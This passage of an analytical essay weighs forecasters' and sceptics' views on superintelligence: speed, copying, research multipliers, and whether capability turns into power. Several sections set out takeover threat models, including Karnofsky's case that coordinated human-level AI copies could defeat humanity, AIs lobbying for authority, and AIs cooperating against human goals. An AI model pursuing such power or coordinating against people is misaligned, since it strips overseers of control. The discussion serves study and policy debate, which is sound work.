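They also notice that letting people use whatever tools they have is a problem, because the standard keeps rising as technology improves. In the extreme, people could meet any standard by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project make a related complaint about predicting elections and wars. They say someone looking for the limit of human forecasting would have pointed to professional pundits in 1980 and to the best individual forecasters in 2010. Narayanan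 and Kapoor now point to teams with simple software.

Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the tools. Their ASI must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The experts have computers and search engines but no modern AI. The ASI should need perhaps a tenth of the time, which for a group of 20,000 means doing 200,000 years of expert work in one year. They thus accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point that human ability includes tools, without counting the AI's own ability as human ability.

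Genewein and colleagues also mention an alternative definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would count as an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. People would then add almost nothing, so the reply reconstructed above has a close published counterpart, though not from the AI Futures Project. Genewein and colleagues decided against this definition partly because it might set a much higher bar, if people can keep improving the results of very capable AI. They also thought the name would mislead, since people would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

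On a single task, however, even a system that often makes mistakes can meet this standard. The program that spotted fake hotel reviews was wrong more than a quarter of the time, and the results were still less accurate when people were involved. The fact that people add nothing to a system's performance is evidence of superintelligence only if it holds across virtually all tasks and for people who know how to use the system well.

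The choice of comparison can shift the arrival of superintelligence by years, or rule it out. For example, an AI might score 60 on some broad measure today and gain 10 points a year, while people who use it add 5 points to its score at first and one point less each year.

| Whom the AI has to beat | Their score | When it beats them |
|---|---|---|
| The best person without AI | 75 | Year 2 |
| A large organisation with 2010 technology | 115 | Year 6 |
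| People using the same AI | The AI's own score plus what they add | Never, though they add nothing from year 5 |

The AI can win the other two comparisons by improving, but it can't win Narayanan and Kapoor's that way as long as its users know when to accept its answers unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with Kokotajlo on every number in the table for year 3 and still disagree with him about whether the AI was superintelligent.

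## The advantages of speed and copying

An AI that only matched the best person at every task would not be a superintelligence by Kokotajlo's definition, but it could still outcompete people. The best surgeon and the best mathematician are different people, and each needs sleep and can only be in one place at a time. An AI with both their skills might work fifty times faster than either, in a million places at once. Kokotajlo pointed to this kind of speed and copying when Narayanan asked him on Bankless how a slight advantage could transform an economy.

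### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom's book distinguishes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, so adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't. Pablo and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence* that such a system must also think at least as fast as an ordinary person.

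The guide compares speed, collective and quality superintelligence to a baker who bakes a cake faster, bakes more cakes or bakes better cakes. Only quality superintelligence requires better thinking, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts that AI could predict elections much better than people don't rule out the other two.

Working faster is usually more useful than adding workers. A person who works ten times faster will find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately will be only a bit quicker than one. Extra workers help most when they can split a task into parts and do them at the same time, and even then they have to spend time communicating. A group has the advantage of varied knowledge and approaches, although a single fast mind could also try several approaches in turn.

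Speed can also improve quality when there is a deadline. If a lawyer has one day to write a brief, an AI that is just as good but thinks fifty times faster has the equivalent of fifty days, so it can read more precedents and write more drafts. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecasters about how much such extra thinking helps.

### Chess and writing

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that limits on human speed are "irrelevant in most areas", because most work doesn't need fast reactions or rapid sequences of calculations. They treat chess as an exception.

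Narayanan explained the point on Bankless by contrasting chess with writing. Chess players do better when they calculate more, so faster computation gives a machine a huge advantage. Writing has other limits, besides disagreement over what counts as good. A writer who knows too little about the world may need to run experiments or deal with people instead of thinking for longer. Narayanan also believes there is a limit to how persuasive a text can be. He thinks most tasks are like writing, so an AI running at fifty times human speed would soon reach limits that speed doesn't remove.

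This is a good argument about how much better the work could get, but it doesn't show that speed has no value. If a novel takes someone two years, an equally good writer working fifty times as fast would finish it in about two weeks. The novel would be no better, and readers may not want fifty times as many novels. But a client who needs a contract or a computer program would often pay to get equally good work sooner, and a company that always finished first would have an advantage over its rivals.

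Narayanan also made an exception for AI research, calling it "a purely computational problem". The forecasters' argument starts with AI research, so if he is right, speed helps most where their argument most depends on it. Narayanan and Kapoor can make this exception and still predict slow effects, because their prediction depends on how long people take to turn AI methods into products and adopt them. In the essay, they say this argument would apply however fast the methods improved. But Narayanan may have conceded more than he needed to. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, and thinking faster wouldn't shorten the time each experiment takes to run.

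### Speeding up AI research 25-fold

The AI Futures Project tried to quantify this in April 2025. The forecasters defined a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. They estimated that it would make the company's software progress 25 times as fast as it would be without AI. Software progress here means better algorithms and data, which get more capability from the same amount of computing power.

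Kokotajlo described part of the calculation on Bankless. Suppose a company replaces its researchers with AIs that work 30 times faster but buys no more chips. In one month, the AIs do 30 months' worth of thinking, but they have only one month's worth of compute for their experiments. Each month of thinking therefore gets a thirtieth of the usual compute. The forecasters had polled researchers at AI companies about how much slower their work would go with less compute, and they used the answers to estimate the slowdown. If having a thirtieth of the compute makes research *k* times slower, the AIs' overall speed is

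30 / *k*.

If *k* is 3, research goes 10 times faster, and if *k* is 10, it goes only 3 times faster. The formula gives a 25-fold speedup only if *k* is 1.2, which would mean that losing 29/30 of their compute slows researchers by only a sixth. That is hard to believe in a field that depends on experiments.

The formula was only one of three methods that the forecasters combined, however, so it did not need to produce the whole 25. Kokotajlo said they then lowered the combined result to be conservative. Another method went through the research process step by step and looked for possible savings. The definition also gives the company far more researchers, all as good as its best one. If *k* were 3 and these researchers chose experiments two and a half times as well as the old staff, the result would again be 25. That would be a large improvement over the average researcher, but it wouldn't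 require an AI better than the company's best researcher.

The forecast depends heavily on the size of the multiplier. The forecasters estimated that people, with no increase in compute, would take 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any human. At a steady 25 times that speed it would take about nine months, and at 5 times nearly four years. The forecasters expected about four months, because they thought the multiplier would rise to 250 along the way. But that rise depends on AIs that think better than people, so speed and copying alone don't justify it.

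A 25-fold speed-up in software progress would also speed up overall AI progress by a smaller factor. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander estimates that better algorithms account for about half of AI scaling since 2020, and more compute for the rest. If compute stopped growing and algorithms improved ten times faster, AI would improve about five times faster. By the same arithmetic, a 25-fold speed-up in software would make overall progress about 12 times faster.

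### When part of the work stays slow

Computer scientists use a rule called Amdahl's law to work out how much one slow step holds back a whole process. If a share *b* of a job stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*).

Suppose a job takes ten hours, and one of those hours is spent waiting for a laboratory test. At fifty times human speed, the other nine hours shrink to about 11 minutes, so the whole job takes 1 hour and 11 minutes, about 8.5 times faster than before. If five of the ten hours are spent waiting, the job still takes more than five hours, so even an enormous gain in thinking speed only about doubles the overall speed.

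| Share of the job that stays slow | Overall gain at 50 times human speed | Limit at unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 times | 50 times |
| 10% | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2 times |

An AI that works at 30 times human speed can produce a 25-fold gain only if less than 1 percent of the work stays at human speed, unless the AI also changes how people do the work.

Narayanan made this objection on Bankless with the example of the internet. It didn't make knowledge work ten times more productive, as people had expected, because looking up facts without going to the library sped up only one step in a longer process. Similarly, a surgeon who operates twice as fast doesn't double the number of patients a hospital can treat, because the patients also need beds, nurses and tests. He expects the slowest task to limit each job and the least productive sector to limit the whole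 economy.

Kokotajlo agreed that bottlenecks matter, but said people can sometimes get around them. He also suggested measuring how fast organisations complete a whole project, bottlenecks included. Building rockets involves buying equipment, testing designs and fixing assembly lines that don't work the first time, but he guessed that SpaceX still makes progress about five times faster than Boeing. He expected superintelligences to be faster than SpaceX by a similar margin.

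This comparison is a better guide to the economy than thinking speed, because it already includes physical delays. The claimed three- to fivefold gain is also fairly modest. If the AIs' only advantage were thinking fifty times faster, they would achieve that gain even if 18 to 32 percent of the work stayed slow. But SpaceX's lead over Boeing may owe a lot to its management, contracts and willingness to lose rockets. That lead also doesn't show that a third company could get equally far ahead of SpaceX.

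The forecasters accounted for bottlenecks in AI research. The AI Futures Project assumed that an AI able to do all the coding would make coding about 100 times faster but research as a whole only 5 times faster, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and discuss the results. Under Amdahl's law, faster coding alone would produce a fivefold gain only if coding took up about 81 percent of the work. The forecasters expect some of the gain to come from organising research differently. Now, one team's experiments can use the chips while another team writes its code. If writing code took almost no time, a company could give more of its chips to the most promising projects.

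*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the objection to the larger multipliers, which rise to 2,000 for full superintelligence. It points out that AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and checking safety, and that speed-ups this large would need almost all of these activities to go faster. In the comments, its author accepted that his objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher must by definition be able to do all the work that researchers at AI companies do, so no slow human steps are left. This definition answers the objection but makes the milestone harder to reach, and the experiments would still need time on the chips.

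The forecasters also argue that better judgement can shrink a bottleneck. Suppose that experiments take half of researchers' time and that AI can't speed them up. Amdahl's law then limits the gain to twofold, but only if the researchers run the same experiments as before. If the AI chooses so well that a quarter as many experiments are enough, the slow half of the work shrinks too. Second Thoughts gives an example of how such gains could multiply to a factor of 2,500. The AI would choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times more from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and need 25 times less compute per experiment.

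These gains come mostly from better thinking. If an AI's judgement is only as good as the best human researcher's, the gap between average and excellent researchers limits how far better choices can reduce the bottleneck. The forecasters think this gap is large because they believe the best researchers are many times more productive than typical ones, but nobody has measured how much of that difference comes from choosing better experiments.

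By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had a newer model in which AI speeds up research less before it can fully automate coding. This change was a large part of why its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later than in the old model. Further improvements in coding also matter less and less because compute for experiments is limited. In some runs of the newer model, superintelligence follows within months of the superhuman AI researcher, while in others the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute. Lifland thought the model might be too pessimistic in one respect, because a company with a vast supply of AI workers could switch to research that needs more thinking and fewer experiments.

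Other researchers have considered accelerations much smaller than 25-fold. METR (2025), working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 forecasters with strong records whether AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers at various AI research tasks by 2027. Even a threefold acceleration would fit three years of progress into one.

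### What copying adds

A human expert takes decades to train and cannot be copied. A trained AI model is a file of numbers, so a company that has one can run as many copies as its chips allow. If one copy is as good as the best mathematician in the world, so is every other copy. Very few people are at the top of a field, so even a thousand copies could greatly increase the amount of work done at that level.

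In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed that someone would develop an AI around 2036 that could do more or less anything a person can do from a computer. Using Ajeya Cotra's estimates, he reasoned that training this AI would take far more computation than running it. The developer could therefore use the computing power that had trained the AI to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Google or Intel, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or research how to run more copies on the same chips.

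Karnofsky concluded that AIs with human-level skills could defeat humanity if they worked together to do so, even without being superintelligent. His point about their numbers applies even if they aren't hostile. His estimate of how many copies could run depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. If each hour of useful work takes ten times as much computation, the developer can run only a tenth as many copies. The estimate is also for one year of work, so the developer would have to keep the chips running to sustain that many copies.

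Copies can also share what they learn. If a developer trains a model further and loads the new version everywhere, every copy improves at once. No human organisation can give all its staff the same new skills overnight. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes such an upgrade in September 2026, when the company moved its agents to a better-trained version of the model partway through its work on the Navier–Stokes equations.

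Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this works so well outside the computer. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. Both learn from practice, but a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could only gradually put the cars into more realistic conditions. They also note that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and that hospitals and firms may not be willing or allowed to share their data. An AI might therefore have to learn separately in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

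These are good reasons to expect slow learning in medicine or driving, but they concern how the first copy learns a skill. Once one copy has learned to drive safely in a city, the developer can put the same skill into every similar car there. But there is little to gain from copying unwritten knowledge elsewhere if it is useful in only one company.

### Why returns diminish

Kokotajlo said on Bankless that there are "massive diminishing returns" to running AIs in parallel. Some of this comes from duplicated effort, as when ten people search for the same fact. Identical copies may be worse than people at avoiding this, since they are likely to have the same first idea. The copies also need compute. The forecasters assume that a company could run its superhuman coders on 5 percent of its compute, which leaves plenty for experiments, but 30 times as many workers will have many more experiments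 to run than the remaining chips can handle.

Copies also share their mistakes. If three forecasters each get 70 percent of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote will be right about 78 percent of the time. With 101 such forecasters, it will almost always be right. But if 101 equally accurate copies of an AI make exactly the same mistakes, their vote will be right only 70 percent of the time, just like a single copy. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because developers can give them different instructions or information, but a belief they all acquired in training will affect most of them in the same way.

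Coordination becomes harder too. A group of 10 has 45 pairs of members who might need to talk to each other, while a group of 10,000 has about 50 million. According to OpenAI, the agents in the Navier–Stokes project sent 2.7 million messages, or about 270 each if there were 10,000 agents. Even if every message had gone to a different pair, most pairs would never have been in direct contact. OpenAI managed the agents much as people manage large organisations, having separate groups explore different approaches and then using its coding tool Codex to pass on the most useful ideas.

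The history of science is also a reason for caution. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four different lists of significant advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so the total number of advances had hardly changed. He blamed organisation, because scientists can read only so many papers and tend to read the ones that others already cite. Another commenter thought scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A researcher who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, agreed, saying that many people could have done the early work but that publishing a new result now took an extremely hard experiment.

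These explanations suggest different things about AI. If the problem is that scientists can't keep up with each other's work, AIs that read everything and share their notes might avoid much of it. If the easy discoveries are gone, a million AI scientists will face the same hard problems as human scientists. The commenters had no evidence to decide between the two. But even if the easy discoveries are gone, the extra scientists may not have been wasted. As the graphene researcher pointed out, few people would expect science to keep its current pace if it shrank to its 1700s size.

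A commenter on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* offered pure mathematics as a case where none of the usual bottlenecks apply. The commenter imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all thinking 1,000 times faster and needing no experiments, and expected mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster. This is a cautious guess, since the faster thinking alone might give a 1,000-fold speedup, and the trillion copies would have to add only a little more.

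### Answers that a computer can check

Many copies are especially useful when it is easy to recognise a right answer. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, and the agents' chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent for 100 agents, 63 percent for 1,000 and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. If a computer can check the answers, the 9,990 or so failures among 10,000 agents only waste computing power. If nobody can tell which answer is right, the result depends on how well someone chooses among the 10,000 candidates.

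Mathematics fits this description well, because software can check every step of a proof written in a suitable language, but much of law does not. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor contrast sorting legal requests by subject, which has clear right answers, with preparing a legal filing, where reasonable people disagree about strategy. Ten thousand AIs could write 10,000 filings overnight, but the lawyer who had to pick one might do little better than if she had only ten to choose from. An AI could help her choose, but if it is a copy of the AIs that wrote the filings, it may overlook the same weaknesses they did.

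OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is a striking example of what many agents can do when a computer can check the answer. The equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million since 2000 to anyone who could settle whether smooth motion can break down. According to OpenAI, its agents proved that it can, by showing that a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI launched the agents on 1 September 2026, and they had the proof about 88 hours later. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and verify it.

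The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. If all of them had worked for the full 88 hours, they would have put in 880,000 hours. That is about 100 years of continuous work, or 440 working years of 2,000 hours each. The true figure is lower, because OpenAI moved many of the agents from other problems partway through.

The project cost little for that much work. Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost $6.5 million, or roughly $15,000 for each of the 440 working years. The internal model may have cost more to run than GPT-6 Astra, but Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put the cost in the "millions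 of dollars".

It is harder to say how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI didn't report what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem with the same model. The closest comparison is a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved a version of it in about 50 hours, or 5,000 agent-hours. The Navier–Stokes proof may have taken up to 176 times as much work, but it was a different problem, and the agents had the Euler solution to build on.

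The model's ability also mattered. OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and says a step change in its performance was one reason for trying the problem. In Bostrom's terms, the result may owe as much to the quality of the model's intelligence as to the number of agents. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the agents worked autonomously but under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, who chose the problems and decided to concentrate on Navier–Stokes after seeing the Euler result.

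There is also a dispute about credit. OpenAI started work after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved two of the prize problems. The pair had spent almost a year on related problems with the help of AI, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their sessions. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. But as Willison suggests, a rumour that a problem has been solved may be enough to make a company spend millions on solving it first. An AI company can do that within days because it only has to assign workers it already has.

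The project shows that thousands of agents can solve a single hard problem by working together for days. This is strong evidence for the forecasters' view in mathematics, and probably in other work where a computer can check the result, such as much of programming. It is much weaker evidence for the tasks that Narayanan compares to writing. AI research falls in between, because a computer can score an experiment, but somebody has to wait for it to run and decide whether the score means anything.

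### A million aliens

Kokotajlo's million aliens, each slightly better than the best humans at everything, combine all these advantages. On Bankless, he added that their population would double every six months and that they would outnumber people in a few years. They would start a very productive and probably militarily powerful colony, and within a couple of years they would be competing with humanity.

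The aliens would multiply a little more slowly than he suggested. After four doublings, or two years, they number 16 million, and they pass eight billion after 13 doublings, or six and a half years. But their number understates what they could do. If each alien also thinks fifty times faster than a person, as the AIs do in Kokotajlo's summary of AI 2027, the first million already do as much thinking as 50 million people. After eight doublings, or four years, they do as much as 12.8 billion. If the population instead started at 300 million, in line with Karnofsky's several hundred million copies, it would pass eight billion after five doublings, or two and a half years, even if its members thought no faster than people.

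These figures measure thinking, which is subject to the same diminishing returns and bottlenecks as before. Twelve billion extra minds would not make a drug trial finish sooner if doctors had to watch the patients for five years. The extra minds could run more trials at once, but only if enough patients volunteered.

Narayanan's answer, that people don't have to treat AIs as an alien colony, also applies to the doubling. Even if AIs had the abilities Kokotajlo described, people would still have to let groups of them work unsupervised and control resources. He also objected to picturing humans on one side and AIs on the other, because this assumes that all the AIs would work towards the same goal. He would rather design them so that some AIs guard against others that malfunction. Karnofsky considers a similar objection in Cold Takes, that many companies and governments would have AI and balance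 each other's power. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs' goals differ from people's and the AIs are willing to cooperate. So the comparison with an alien species depends partly on whether the AIs would cooperate, which their speed and number don't determine.

Narayanan is right that AIs don't multiply by themselves as a species does. Thirteen doublings make the population 8,192 times larger, and if each AI needs as much computing power as before, someone has to build and power 8,192 times as many chips. Governments and investors could refuse to support this at many points. But a company can also double its AI population by halving the computation each copy needs. That takes no new data centre, and people outside the company might not know about it.

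## Whether greater ability leads to greater power

However fast and numerous AI systems become, they can run a factory only if somebody puts them in charge or fails to keep them out. An AI that could manage a shipping line better than any person would have no effect on shipping if its owner only gave it exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor base their view of safety on this difference between capability and power, which is why they would rather discuss those two things than superintelligence.

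### From capability to loss of control

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes the danger as a causal chain in which AI becomes more capable, its capability brings it power, and its power leads to people losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep growing, so they see two places to break the chain. People can stop capable systems from becoming powerful, or try to make sure that powerful systems don't act against human interests.

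Narayanan and Kapoor write that people who fear superintelligence are pessimistic about keeping power from a very capable system, and therefore concentrate on alignment, which means training AI to behave in line with human values and expectations. They call their own view "precisely the opposite". In their guide, they add that many limits on the power of AI systems are, and should be, external to the systems, so that an AI can't remove those limits by improving its own design.

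Kokotajlo wants people to act before either of these steps, and before companies build an army of superintelligences. On Bankless, he agreed that a civilisation relying on alignment has already made a mistake, because it has let such an army go to work in the economy.

| Where to break the chain | What it requires | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI becomes extremely capable | Companies hold back, or governments make them | Kokotajlo, by preference |
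| Between capability and power | People withhold authority and resources | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Between power and loss of control | The AI's goals fit people's | The forecasters, if the other two fail |

The two camps agree about what people should do now. In their joint article, Kapoor and colleagues say that nobody should let current AI systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on their own. The forecasters add in a footnote that it may make sense to hand over important responsibilities later, once someone has rigorously shown that the AIs are aligned or adequately controlled. The camps disagree about whether people will keep withholding power as AI improves.

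### Why the forecasters expect power to follow

Kokotajlo said on Bankless that capability and power are "separable in principle" but will tend to go together in practice. To explain why, he described a company that automates its research and ends up with superintelligence, which is extremely valuable but can't be fully used without permits, money and factories. The company tells the government that China is building its own version and will use it everywhere, including in its armed forces. Fearing that it will lose to China, the government cuts regulations and sets up special economic zones where AIs can run things, while China's leaders reason the same way about the United States. Kokotajlo compared this with the Second World War, when the United States converted car factories to build planes and cut red tape to speed up the change.

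In this scenario, AI can become powerful without anyone wanting it to, if each side fears its rival more than it fears the AI.

The AI Futures Project also thinks that the boldest users matter more than typical ones, and that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and militaries. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so little stops them from using their newest models. The forecasters cite a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also cite contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI companies in the summer of 2025, over a year earlier than in their scenario.

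These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because using AI isn't the same as giving it authority. An official who has a chatbot draft a memo still decides whether to send it. The forecasters' tariff example is more relevant. In April 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs on different countries, since four popular models recommended the same odd calculation. The government denies it. If it did happen, an AI shaped a decision about world trade without any formal authority, so withholding authority would not have prevented it.

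Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need a deeper analysis. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but it leaves them without an answer about one of the three adopters, perhaps the one with the most reason to fear a rival.

### Autonomy as a skill

Kokotajlo's definition of superintelligence seems to narrow the gap between capability and power, because it includes acting autonomously towards goals among the relevant tasks. He told Narayanan that a system meeting the definition would be an agent and not just a tool. But a system could be able to act autonomously without being allowed to, just as a trained pilot sitting in the passenger cabin has no control over the plane. It could therefore meet the definition while its owner kept it shut away.

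Autonomy changes how much people lose by refusing permission. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, gives the example of driverless taxis, which would be useless if passengers had to specify every action and which have to avoid accidents when there is no time to consult anyone. People who want the service therefore have to give up some control. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that letting AI carry out larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation", but they expect the added risk to discourage it.

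A self-driving taxi decides when to brake but not where its owner expands next. Such narrow authority can add up across many systems, though. A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that chief executives could hand over many of their decisions to many different AI systems, each good at only a few things. A company might then depend on AI for nearly everything, even if no one had decided to put AI in charge.

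Some abilities could also help an AI gain permission. The superintelligent lobbyists that Kokotajlo expects might persuade the government that decides what AIs may do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't become much more persuasive than trained people, but if they are wrong, capability could lead quite directly to power. Their plan to withhold power therefore depends partly on that prediction, although they present power as more important than ability.

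### Who grants authority

Narayanan thinks the forecasters exaggerate the role of AI companies. He said on Bankless that everyday organisations, such as schools, banks, hospitals, law firms and government agencies, will set the limits on AI's power. They can use AI with oversight or hand over "crazy amounts of power" for what he expects to be small gains in efficiency. He expects legal liability to make them careful, as Air Canada's chatbot case showed. The World Economic Forum's *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* (2026) argues that because an AI agent has no legal accountability or reputation to lose, the organisation using it has to define how freely it may pursue a goal and what it may do.

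The forecasters cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor instead cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. They argue that doctors know the difference between asking for an opinion and delegating a decision, and that malpractice law and professional codes reinforce that distinction. Scott Alexander, a doctor, describes colleagues typing in a treatment plan and asking the AI whether it sees any red flags. The doctor still decides in that case, so even the 76 percent figure is compatible with doctors keeping nearly all their authority.

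Competition doesn't always reward recklessness either. Of the four self-driving car developers the essay compares, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. It is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and competition from TikTok led its rivals to rely more on such algorithms. Liability can restrain a company only if someone can trace the damage back to it. That is easy when an AI crashes a car, but a company whose AI gives slightly bad financial advice to millions of people may never be sued.

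A rough calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much of the dispute is about quantities. Suppose a firm could save $3 million a year by letting an AI sign contracts without approval, but there is a 5 percent chance each year of a mistake that costs it $100 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so the firm refuses. Then a competitor delegates its own contracts, and holding back would cost the firm another $4 million in lost business. Delegating is now worth $7 million against an expected loss of $5 million, so the firm does it, although the AI is no better than before. In general, delegation pays when

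*g* + *r* > *p* × *L*,

where *g* is the direct gain, *r* is the business the firm would otherwise lose to rivals, *p* is the chance of a serious mistake and *L* is what the mistake would cost the firm.

Narayanan expects *g* to be small in most fields and *L* to be large, while Kokotajlo expects *g* to be massive in many fields and *r* to matter a great deal. Liability law affects *L*. If the firm could leave four-fifths of the damage to its customers, its expected loss would fall to $1 million, and it would delegate even without a competitor. A more capable AI may raise *g* and lower *p*. If the chance of a serious mistake fell to 2 percent, the expected loss would be $2 million, and the firm would again delegate without a competitor.

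Narayanan and Kapoor's own account also implies that AI systems can earn authority by being good at their work. They argue that an AI will have to perform reliably in less critical settings before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. This is a good reason to doubt that a system with no common sense would end up running a company. Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. If trust depends on reliability, a system that often gives brilliant answers but is unreliable may still get very little authority. Strong AGI, however, matches the best people in reliability by definition, so on this account organisations would gradually have more reason to trust it.

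### The political fight

The other restraint Narayanan names is public opposition. Americans are more apprehensive than excited about AI, and he thinks people could organise a backlash if AI companies sought an authoritarian partnership with the government. He noted that opponents would only have to keep the government from subsidising AI companies and creating special zones for them. If AIs ended up running factories, holding legal authority or owning wealth, he said, "we've already lost", even if no catastrophe followed, because AIs having such power would be incompatible with democracy.

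Kokotajlo imagined Narayanan in 2028, writing op-eds against giving superintelligences so much responsibility, while the president and other powerful people shouted him down in the name of beating China. Kokotajlo agreed that such power would be dangerous, but thought opposing it was "a political fight that you're going to lose". He also accepted that the economic transformation would take longer than the one year he expects if the government resisted the lobbying. Narayanan conceded that he would retire if national policy came to revolve around a race to AGI.

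They disagree about whether the race is likely, and partly about whether predicting it makes it more likely. Narayanan worried that AI 2027 would encourage the arms race it describes. Kokotajlo said this was also his main concern about it, but that the companies would warn the president about China anyway. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that countries have little to gain from careless adoption, since accidents mostly harm the country that allows them. They compare AI with nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one for nuclear weapons. The comparison works for hospitals and power grids but not for the armed forces, which they exclude. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, written for the research organisation RAND, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) treat the two problems as interdependent. They argue that humans can keep meaningful agency alongside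 AI only if there is enough stability among competing powers.

### Conceptual and empirical parts of the dispute

Capability and power are conceptually distinct. Being able to run a factory is different from running one, and no experiment could show otherwise. Chess programs are far better than any person at chess but have no power over anyone. So a definition of superintelligence based on performance can't by itself establish that a system is dangerous.

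A system can also have power without much ability, and without anyone deciding to grant it. *Understanding AI as a social technology* describes markets and bureaucracies as vast, impersonal systems that process information and determine people's lives, although they aren't intelligent in the way people are. The market can close a town's steelworks, for example, without anyone having given it that power. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that intelligence is the wrong thing to study, but it should worry anyone who relies on withholding permission to limit a system's power, because a system can become powerful when many people separately find it convenient to use.

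How closely power follows capability is an empirical question. Suppose that 60 out of 100 superhuman systems gained wide authority within five years, compared with 5 out of 100 weaker ones. Capability would be an excellent warning sign, even though the other 40 superhuman systems did not gain wide authority in that time. Forecasters would need a word for very high capability, and "superintelligence" would do. If the figures were 12 and 10, forecasters could learn much more about which systems were dangerous by asking what their owners allowed them to do.

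One company's decision to give an AI authority or withhold it therefore doesn't refute either the forecasters or Narayanan and Kapoor. It also doesn't affect whether superintelligence is a coherent concept. The essay's chain starts with systems of ever greater capability, so Narayanan and Kapoor also need some way to refer to them.

### How much authority AI had in 2026

The clearest case of growing authority is inside an AI company, where the forecasters said to look. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Anthropic has begun to publish estimates of how much of its research its own model leads. The estimate for August was 26 percent, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and humans supervised the work, so leading a project did not mean having final authority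 over it.

METR studied Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI was speeding up the work mainly by assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's staff had therefore delegated a lot of work in six months without handing over the research as a whole.

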